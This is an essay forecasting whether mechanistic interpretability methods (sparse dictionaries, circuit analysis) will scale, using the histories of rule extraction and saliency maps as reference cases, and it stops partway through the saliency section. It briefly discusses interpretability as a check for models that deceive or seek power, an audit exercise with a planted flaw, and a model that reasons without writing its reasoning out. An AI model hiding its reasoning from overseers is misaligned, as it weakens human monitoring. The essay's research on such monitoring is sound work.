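# What past failures of explanation methods to scale predict for current interpretability research

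## What is being forecast, and what counts as failing to scale?

Interpretability research tries to explain why trained neural networks produce the outputs they do. Since about 1990, researchers have proposed a succession of explanation methods, which are procedures for making a network, or one of its decisions, understandable to a person. Rule extraction rewrites a network as a list of if-then rules. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, and LIME and SHAP score the parts of any kind of input by their influence. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers inside a network. As networks grew or tests became stricter, all of these methods delivered less than their supporters had promised.

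The best-known current methods belong to mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that practitioners in this field compare themselves to programmers working back from a finished program to its source code. One of their two main tools, sparse dictionaries, rewrites a network's internal numbers as sums of a few directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The other, circuit analysis, looks for the small part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Whether these tools will remain useful on the largest language models is an open question, and what happened to older methods is one of the few pieces of evidence that does not come from the people building the new ones.

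### What there is to explain

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 2 and 0.3 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 and passes 0.7 to the next layer. This output is called an activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model takes in text cut into short pieces and calculates a probability for each possible next piece, using billions of weights or more.

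Training sets those weights without anyone choosing them. It starts from random values and adjusts them, over an enormous number of examples, in whatever direction makes the output slightly better. For this reason, generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying of the researcher Chris Olah that his Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei repeats in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

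Calling such a system a "black box" is a little misleading. As Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, researchers know all the weights and the whole order of the calculation, but not what knowledge the weights encode. Anyone with the file can reproduce the 0.7 without learning what it was for. Many neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. The extent of this problem is disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, in models of up to trillions of weights. If that is right, it would help interpretability but weaken the case for sparse dictionaries, which are meant to separate the unrelated things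 a neuron responds to.

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false. Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia, but does so by relying on the typeface that one hospital prints in the corner. An explanation that highlights the lungs would seem plausible to a doctor but misdescribe the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a measure of how well an explanation fits a model, and want explanations to be causal and falsifiable. In the X-ray case, that means removing the typeface and checking whether the classification changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, accordingly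 makes validation a separate step, after decomposing the network into parts and describing what each part does.

### Three ways of failing to scale

Frontier scale means both the size of the most capable models of the day and how they are used, including long chains of reasoning and tools such as web browsers and code. A method that has only been shown to work on a huge model answering one-line questions has not yet been tested at frontier scale.

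An explanation method can fail to scale because the work it requires grows too fast. A team that needs a week to describe a thousand neurons would need about 190 years to describe ten million, even if the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. If the team must also check how each pair of neurons interacts, ten thousand times as many neurons means a hundred million times as many pairs. Davies and Khakzar regard detailed analysis of every neuron in a billion-weight model as intractable, and add that the field has no accepted way of deciding which neurons to prioritize. The amount of work is also the obstacle most likely to shrink, since Anthropic already has an AI system write the labels that people once wrote by hand.

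Explanations can also be unfaithful to the model. A method might report that a spam filter reacts to the word "prize", even though deleting the word from a thousand messages changes none of the filter's classifications. The explanations may have been accurate on small networks and become less so on large ones, or they may never have been accurate and nobody ran the test that would have shown it. Only the first is strictly a failure to scale, but the forecast should cover both because the method fails its users equally in either case. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay hostile to the current programme, cites saliency maps that barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

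A method can also fail by being unnecessary, even if it runs and gives accurate explanations. Suppose a dictionary that takes a month of computing to produce catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, while an ordinary classifier trained in an afternoon catches 94. The classifier is the baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to justify its use. Baselines improve, so a method can pass this test one year and fail it the next without having changed.

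### The forecast, in a form that time can settle

The forecast covers three narrow claims, each with a deadline of 31 December 2028, because two people with opposite hunches would not accept the same answer to the broader question, "Will interpretability scale?"

The *full-explanation claim* is that a method will account for most of a frontier model's behaviour on realistic tasks. Researchers already have a way to measure how far sparse dictionaries fall short of this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auxiliary network that learns the dictionary, takes in activations and returns an approximation of them. Researchers can replace the original activations with the approximation, let the model run on, and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) converts this damage into training compute by asking how much less compute would have produced a model that bad. With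 a dictionary of the time inserted at a single layer, the model usually performed like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. The conversion matters because raw error scores can make the damage look smaller than it is. A rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to losing much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The conversion is also rough, as the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda replied, since the right curve for converting error into compute is hard to find. Even with an accurate approximation of the activations, researchers must still be able to say what makes each direction active before they have an explanation.

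For circuits, the difficulty is the word "most". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a circuit as closely replicating the full model's performance on a *narrow* task, and researchers usually pick the task. Even a celebrated finding can explain only a little of how a model gets from input to output. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B using "induction heads", components that find an earlier A and attend to what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that under the strictest definition, this describes a single component and leaves open how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to a prediction.

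The *added-value claim* is weaker. It holds that a method will find or fix things in frontier models that simpler methods miss with similar time and compute. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether those teams would have done as well without the tools. A fair test would give teams with and without the tools equal hours and computing budgets.

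The last claim is the *residual-use claim*, that a method will remain in use in some narrower role, such as detecting one kind of behaviour or suggesting hypotheses for other methods to check. This standard is deliberately low, and a method could meet it just because people keep using it out of habit.

| Claim | Sparse dictionaries pass if | Circuit analysis passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | a frontier model running on dictionary reconstructions at all layers still performs, on realistic tasks, like a model trained with at least half its compute, and written descriptions predict when most directions become active | on more than half of a set of realistic tasks that outsiders picked, researchers find circuits that reproduce the model's performance and predict the effects of interventions |
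| Added value | in two independent studies of frontier models, investigators with dictionaries find or fix problems that investigators with baselines and equal resources miss | in two independent studies of frontier models, tracing a circuit reveals a cause or a repair that baselines miss for the same effort |
| Residual use | a frontier developer reports using a dictionary during 2028 in monitoring or auditing its models | an investigation of a frontier model published in 2028 takes a hypothesis from a circuit, and another method confirms it |

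The numbers are conventions. I use "half" to put a number on "most", and I require two studies to guard against a single lucky result. I count only published evidence, which biases the verdict towards failure because companies don't publish some of their results.

The success of other kinds of tools does not count as success for these two, even when the tools come from the same laboratories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system that translates activations into sentences, which Anthropic used in auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Success for that system is little evidence in favour of dictionaries, and the system may well become a competing method that dictionaries have to outperform.

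Recent changes in two teams' priorities already affect these claims differently. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both moves make a full explanation by 2028 less likely, if only because fewer people are looking for one. They are not evidence against added value, which both teams say is now their aim.

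The deadline is the end of 2028, which allows a year's slippage from Anthropic's goal, stated in 2025, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own bet was on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Failure on all three claims by the end of 2028 would count against Anthropic's goal but leave Amodei's bet open.

### Base rates and reference classes

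A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. It is the prediction to make about a case when you know only its category, and further details adjust that prediction rather than replace it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city. If you then learned that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you would raise your guess from that average.

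The frequency depends on the choice of reference class, which is the set of cases used to calculate it. An aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own model and the class of its airline's fleet, and the accident rate differs among them. The choice is already contentious for explanation methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods at a time when scepticism about saliency methods was growing. If the two belong in separate classes, the failure of saliency maps is weak evidence about circuit analysis. A sceptic would answer that supporters of each new method have had some reason to think it unlike the last.

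Kahneman became interested in the subject after a forecasting failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked its members how long the draft would take, and they guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The book took eight years, though Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke. His argument for the "outside view", as he and Amos Tversky named it, is that people who plan from the details of their own project cannot foresee the particular things that will go wrong, whereas the record of other projects already includes such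 problems.

There is some statistical evidence that forecasters who compare a question with similar past cases tend to be more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed the written reasons for predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another looked to past launches and noted that the last known one of that kind was in 2017. Over four years of one tournament, use of such comparisons correlated with accuracy at 0.32, more strongly than any other feature of the writing that the study measured. In a separate tournament with 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18. These correlations are modest, and they may arise because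 good forecasters do many things well. The tournament questions also suited the method better than this one does, since they closed within weeks or months and often concerned events with a long record. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that shrewd insight into an unusual case will sometimes beat a crude comparison class. Four histories of explanation methods are a crude class, and although they give a forecast a starting point, they are too few to support a precise percentage.

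### What depends on the answer

People are already making funding and career decisions based on guesses about whether interpretability will scale. In spring 2025 Amodei urged rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, said that Anthropic was investing in start-ups, and called it an ideal time to join the field. A month later an AI Frontiers article recommended reducing funding because of the field's track record. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how financial and social incentives have led researchers from an older tradition of language-model analysis to adopt the "mechanistic" label, so a wrong guess would also affect researchers outside the group that first made it.

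More is at stake for safety plans. Amodei expects that something like a brain scan, which would check inside a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, will be a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable systems. The fallback, reading what models write, including their written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a developer counted on dictionaries and circuits to catch what that writing leaves out, and found in 2028 that they added nothing to methods that take fewer resources, it would need another way to inspect activations and would have had little time to test it.

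## Why did rule extraction stall on small networks?

Rule extraction, the oldest of the four methods, ran into trouble on networks with a few dozen neurons. Even a small network, then, can behave in ways that don't fit into a description short enough to read. When forecasting how methods will scale, it is easy to confuse a network's size with how much of its behaviour such a description can cover.

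Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine to explain the conclusions of expert systems that used neural networks. By the mid-1990s, researchers in a small field were trying to turn trained networks into lists of if-then rules or into decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests that end in an answer. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, argued that this would give users grounds to trust a system, because they could follow its decisions, and might let scientists find patterns in it that nobody had noticed.

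Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that if a network's inputs are all either on or off, a perfectly accurate list of rules always exists, because the number of input combinations is finite, but nobody knew whether the list could be short.

### Reading rules off the weights

Decompositional methods derive a rule for when each neuron in a network switches on, then chain the rules together from input to output.

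Craven gives the example of a single unit with five on/off inputs and the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9:

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ > 9

Three rules describe it completely. The unit is on if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on, if x₁ and x₂ are on and x₅ is off, or if x₁ and x₃ are on and x₅ is off. To shorten the list, count "x₅ is off" as a condition worth 4 points, which means adding 4 to both sides:

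6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 4(1 − x₅) > 13

Without x₁ the total can't exceed 12, so x₁ must be on. The other three conditions must then supply more than 7 points, and any two of them supply 8. So the unit is on when x₁ is on and at least two of the three conditions "x₂ on", "x₃ on" and "x₅ off" hold. This is an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N listed conditions to hold. Here it replaces only three ordinary rules, but a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252.

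Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a procedure. It groups a unit's connections by similar weight, gives every connection in a group the group's average, and discards groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on. It then retrains the thresholds, writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the result. In one example, a unit has four connections of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. The four small ones can never change the outcome, so the rule becomes that the unit switches on when at least two of the three large ones are active.

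Towell and Shavlik tested the M-of-N procedure on two problems in molecular biology. The network had to recognise promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) and find the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out of a gene's message. For promoters, an older method that searched for sufficient sets of connections produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N procedure produced far fewer rules, and they matched the network's accuracy on new examples. Towell and Shavlik admitted that these rules were "somewhat murky", but they were much easier to follow than the network's 3,000 connections.

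These networks were easier to extract rules from, however, because Towell and Shavlik had built them from textbook rules before training. The weights already fell into groups and the units already had names. Craven and others later used special training to make ordinary networks behave similarly. In his thesis, Craven objects that this avoids the question, because the specially trained network may not perform best on the problem.

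The rules also failed to reproduce most of the network's mistakes. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99 percent of the time for promoters and 93 percent for gene boundaries. On the examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for gene boundaries. These two figures are rough because the network got few training examples wrong, but an engineer trying to understand its mistakes would have learned little from these rules.

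Zhou later described this as a general dilemma. When a network makes a mistake, a rule can copy the mistake and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree. Zhou argued that researchers had been trying both to build a readable classifier, for which accuracy matters, and to understand the network, for which fidelity matters. Even fidelity measures faithfulness only crudely, because rules can reach the network's answers by a different process.

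### Too many combinations to check

The most direct way to get exact rules is to run the network on every possible input and record each output. Each additional on/off input doubles the work, so n inputs require 2ⁿ runs: 32 for Craven's unit, about a million for 20 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 50. The promoter problem has 57 positions with four possible letters at each, or roughly 2 × 10³⁴ sequences. Checking a billion sequences per second would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Even when an exhaustive run is possible, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler observe in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that the resulting rules are usually as hard to understand as the network.

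Searching through possible rules is generally no better than searching through possible inputs. Each input can be "on", "off" or absent in a rule, so n inputs give 3ⁿ candidates. Looking at one unit at a time reduces this to 2ⁿ, because the sign of a weight shows which way that input pushes the unit. Early methods also limited the number of conditions in a rule, but Towell and Shavlik found that for one of the DNA problems, even the lowest safe limit could mean considering more than 100,000 sets. Their own procedure avoids most of this search by treating similar connections as interchangeable, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to a unit.

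That made the computation manageable but didn't keep the output short. A method that writes rules for every unit produces a longer list for a larger network. Craven notes that this happens even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Craven also found that the methods that placed the fewest restrictions on the kind of network tended to scale worst.

### TREPAN

Pedagogical methods leave the weights alone. They treat the network as a black box, feed it inputs, and fit a readable model to its answers. LIME later did the same thing in the neighbourhood of a single input. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, builds a decision tree for the whole network:

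1. It runs the training examples through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, right or wrong.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single endpoint, or leaf, and repeatedly picks the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most. The score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 10 percent of inputs and gets half of them wrong (0.05) comes before one that receives 40 percent and gets a tenth wrong (0.04).
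3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach that leaf, it makes up more inputs that satisfy the tests on the way there, and asks the network to classify them.
4. It finds the best single test for separating the network's answers, then tries to improve it by building it up into an M-of-N test.
5. It stops splitting a leaf when nearly all the inputs there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

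An ordinary tree-building program has less data at each level down the tree, so it chooses the lowest tests from a handful of examples. TREPAN solves this by making up inputs and querying the network about them. But this version draws each feature separately from its overall distribution, so it may query the network about combinations that never occur in practice.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. The last column of the table below is calculated from the others. On the heart data, the network was wrong in 15.5 percent of cases and TREPAN's tree in 18.2 percent, and they disagreed in 5.9 percent. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Both were wrong in (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9 percent of cases, so the tree repeated about 90 percent of the network's mistakes.

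| Problem | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN | Network's mistakes that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 90% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 83% |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 40% |
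| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 58% |

TREPAN succeeded at producing good small trees, but had mixed success at describing the network. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, with statistically significant differences on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, although an M-of-N test takes longer to read than a simple one. The trees repeated most of the network's mistakes on the two problems with about a dozen features, but only around half on the two with about 60. Four problems are too few to establish a trend, but this difference is what one would expect if a tree of fixed size captures less of a more complicated function.

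Craven and Shavlik claimed that TREPAN "scales well to large networks", though their largest network had a single layer of 40 hidden units (the units between input and output). The claim is reasonable for computing time, because TREPAN doesn't use the network's internals and a bigger network only makes each query slower. But a tree of 15 tests may not be enough to describe a bigger network, and Craven and Shavlik conceded that some problems may need very large trees for high fidelity.

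### Functions with no short description

A year earlier, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* had shown how quickly a description can grow. Its method accepts only rules it can prove. To test a rule, it takes a range for each input, calculates the range of values each unit could then have, and checks whether the opposite answer is impossible.

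Thrun applied rule extraction to a network with five hidden units that had learned the movements of a robot arm, and looked for rules to tell safe joint positions from ones in which the arm would hit the table. Some rules were very general. Under one, the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, which covers 17.1 percent of all positions. But the first ten rules together covered only 30.2 percent, the first hundred 47.8 percent, the first thousand 61.6 percent, and the first ten thousand 84.4 percent. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, while each rule describes a box, so covering the positions near the border takes ever smaller boxes.

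Thrun also could not have read the rules off individual units, because the network's representation was distributed and no single unit stood for something like "close to the table". Sparse dictionaries are meant to overcome this difficulty. Thrun concluded that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

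Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. This means that a method that was fast in every case would also lead to fast solutions for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Golea found the same for learning rules directly from data, so the difficulty isn't specific to networks.

Trees are no easier. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) shows that finding the smallest decision tree is NP-hard even for a learner that, like TREPAN, can query the function it is trying to describe. The paper cites an earlier proof by Feldman of a similar result for rules of the form "A and B, or C and D". In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved that it is still NP-hard to find a tree within twice the smallest size, or within any other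 fixed multiple. They mention turning a trained model into a readable tree as one application of decision tree learning.

Checking an extracted rule is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows this by translating a logical formula into a small network whose output reaches 1 only if some setting of the variables makes the formula true. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A single counterexample refutes such a rule, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. The result covers M-of-N rules as well as simpler ones.

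These proofs all concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier. I would put less weight on the proofs than on Thrun's robot arm. Koch and colleagues assume that a small tree exists and show that it can be hard to find. But many networks may have no small tree, and then a faster search would not help.

### After the 1990s

Craven and Shavlik, two of the field's leading researchers, wrote in *Rule Extraction* (1999) that after nearly ten years of active research the technology had not had the impact it should have. They argued that the need for readable descriptions was greater than ever, and they blamed the field's priorities rather than the idea, saying that researchers were overlooking several important issues. Some years later Diederich, Tickle and Geva described significant applications in *Quo vadis?*, but data-mining software still generally left rule extraction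 out. They listed a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets among the obstacles.

Researchers eventually applied both approaches to deep networks, which have several hidden layers. DeepRED, from 2016, extracts rules one layer at a time and merges them. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton trained soft decision trees to imitate an image classifier. These trees weigh all the pixels at every branch, so each test is about as hard to read as a neuron. Craven trained a tree in 1996 to imitate a network that ran elevators, and other researchers have since trained trees to imitate other controllers. Such a tree can be useful even if it copies the network imperfectly, because engineers can install it in the network's place and analyse what it will do.

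The aims of rule extraction have since become modest. For example, in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) trained a network with five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters to predict whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. The network was right 76.4 percent of the time, and a decision tree trained to imitate it was right 71.8 percent of the time. They accepted that such a tree isn't guaranteed to match the network, and added to each leaf an estimate of how often it does. A chemist can then rely on the parts of the tree that follow the network closely and ignore the rest. The ten inputs were properties such as molecular weight, chosen partly because chemists understand them, and a tree that tested individual pixels or word fragments would be much less useful.

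### The three claims

Rule extraction failed on the *full-explanation claim* long before networks became large. It came close for small networks that Towell and Shavlik had built from rules. For an ordinary network with five hidden units, ten thousand rules left 15.6 percent of the cases uncovered. The obstacle was more the shape of what the network had learned than the network's size, so better hardware could not have removed it.

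The *added-value claim* held up at the scale of the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik got better small decision trees by extracting them from a trained network than by learning them directly from the data, which is a fair baseline. I know of no comparable improvement on the largest networks of any later period, and one is unlikely for language models because the method needs readable inputs. I count the claim as a success on small tables of data and a failure at frontier scale.

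People still extract decision trees to summarise models of tabular data and to replace small controllers with trees they can check. These uses have lasted thirty years, but on models far smaller than the most capable ones of the day.

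## Why did saliency maps lose their standing as explanations?

Rule extraction tried to describe everything a network does, and the descriptions became too long to read. Saliency maps avoid this problem by explaining one decision at a time. A map has one value for each pixel of a picture, however large the network is. Davies and Khakzar recount that before large language models, "explaining" a deep network most often meant scoring its inputs in this way. Saliency maps lost their standing after 2018, when researchers began to test whether the maps matched what the networks compute.

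### From gradients to heat maps

An image classifier gives each possible class, such as "wolf", a score S and picks the class with the highest one. The basic saliency map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels:

Mᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and Mᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If Mᵢ is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Software then displays the Mᵢ values as a heat map, often without their signs.

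The gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a pixel that matters a great deal. Suppose the score rises in step with x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would wipe out the whole score. This defect is called saturation. Integrated Gradients addresses it by choosing a baseline picture b, usually a black one, and averaging the gradient over the blends between b and the real picture:

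IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is what the pixel contributes.

Other refinements dealt mainly with how the maps looked. Raw gradients are speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each neuron as it works back from the score to the pixels. This produces crisp outlines, though Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, see no clear sense in which the more attractive maps are better.

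Grad-CAM finds the regions of an image that count towards a particular class, but loses fine detail. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels each record where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each channel by its average gradient for the class, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values. This produces a coarse heatmap, which Guided Grad-CAM multiplies by the guided backpropagation map to restore the detail.

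### The 2018 sanity checks

A saliency map can help someone debug a network only if the map depends on that network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this dependence in two ways.

In the first test, they replaced the weights nearest a trained network's output with random numbers and recomputed the maps. They then did the same to the next layer down, repeating this until nothing the network had learned was left. They also tried randomising a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. Their main experiments used Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of over a million labelled photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

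In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. That network did no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured how similar two maps were by the rank correlation of their pixel values, with and without their signs. For ImageNet, it added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. A map compared with random noise scores about zero on all of these measures.

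Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed in the first test, no matter how many layers were randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after every weight was randomised.

For Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began when signs were included, but stayed high when they were ignored. In the unsigned maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so someone looking at them could easily have missed that the network was broken.

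Adebayo and colleagues traced the outlines in saliency maps to convolutional networks' use of the same small filters across the whole picture. Different neurons activate along an edge than in the uniform areas nearby, so the gradient differs there too, even if the filters are random. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the picture itself appears in the map. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced strikingly similar images. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted is likely to conclude that the network relied on the bird.

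### Removing the highlighted pixels

At a minimum, a saliency map should depend on the network's weights. A stricter requirement is that the pixels it highlights contain the information the network needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every picture with each method, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new networks should lose.

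Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels does badly on them, whichever pixels are missing. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent.

| How the removed 90 percent of pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining (lower means a better ranking) |
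|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.1% |

The three basic methods were worse than random choice, partly because they ranked pixels with strongly negative values last. Squaring the values made all three slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image before averaging them, did far better, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. They noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the basic methods removed pixels scattered over the picture.

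That difference complicates the result, because a retrained network can fill in a scattered pixel from its neighbours. Accuracy would then hold up even if the original network had relied on exactly the pixels that the map highlighted. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this reading. On small images, removing up to 70 percent of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy, while Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs, did well. Smoothing another method's maps raised its score to about Grad-CAM's level. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions a further flaw, which is that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network clues about what was there.

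The removal test is therefore stronger evidence for the methods that pass it than against those that fail. Some methods pass both this test and the weight randomisation test, including those in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which find the important regions by masking parts of the image.

### What people learn from the maps

Saliency maps made people only slightly better at predicting what a network would do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 people guessed whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures, after seeing how it had handled similar ones. Participants who saw saliency maps of the similar pictures guessed right 60.7 percent of the time, against 55.1 percent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). With or without maps, participants were poor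 at predicting the network's mistakes, guessing right for only 36.7 percent of the animals it missed.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with 1,150 participants, of whom they analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied a network's answers, some with maps and some without, and then all predicted its answers to new pictures with no maps shown. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. By the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1 percent of the time, against 62.9 percent for people trained without maps. The gain was smaller on a leaf-classification task, where people trained with SmoothGrad maps scored 86.3 percent, against 78.6 percent for those trained without maps. None of the six methods tested helped people predict how a standard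 ImageNet network would classify two species of fox that it often confused.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the reader doesn't learn whether the network is using the ear's shape, colour or size. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) shows two pictures of water birds with nearly identical Grad-CAM maps. The network labels one bird an eared grebe and the other a horned grebe, and one of the labels is wrong. Colin and colleagues also found that a standard faithfulness score did not predict which methods helped people, so improving the maps on that score would not necessarily make them more useful.

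To debug a model, people must notice problems that nobody has pointed out to them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale. When a network relied on the background, the maps showed it, and the network's median rating fell from 4 out of 5 to 2 with two of the three methods. But some participants still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they noticed its wrong predictions, which were visible without the maps.

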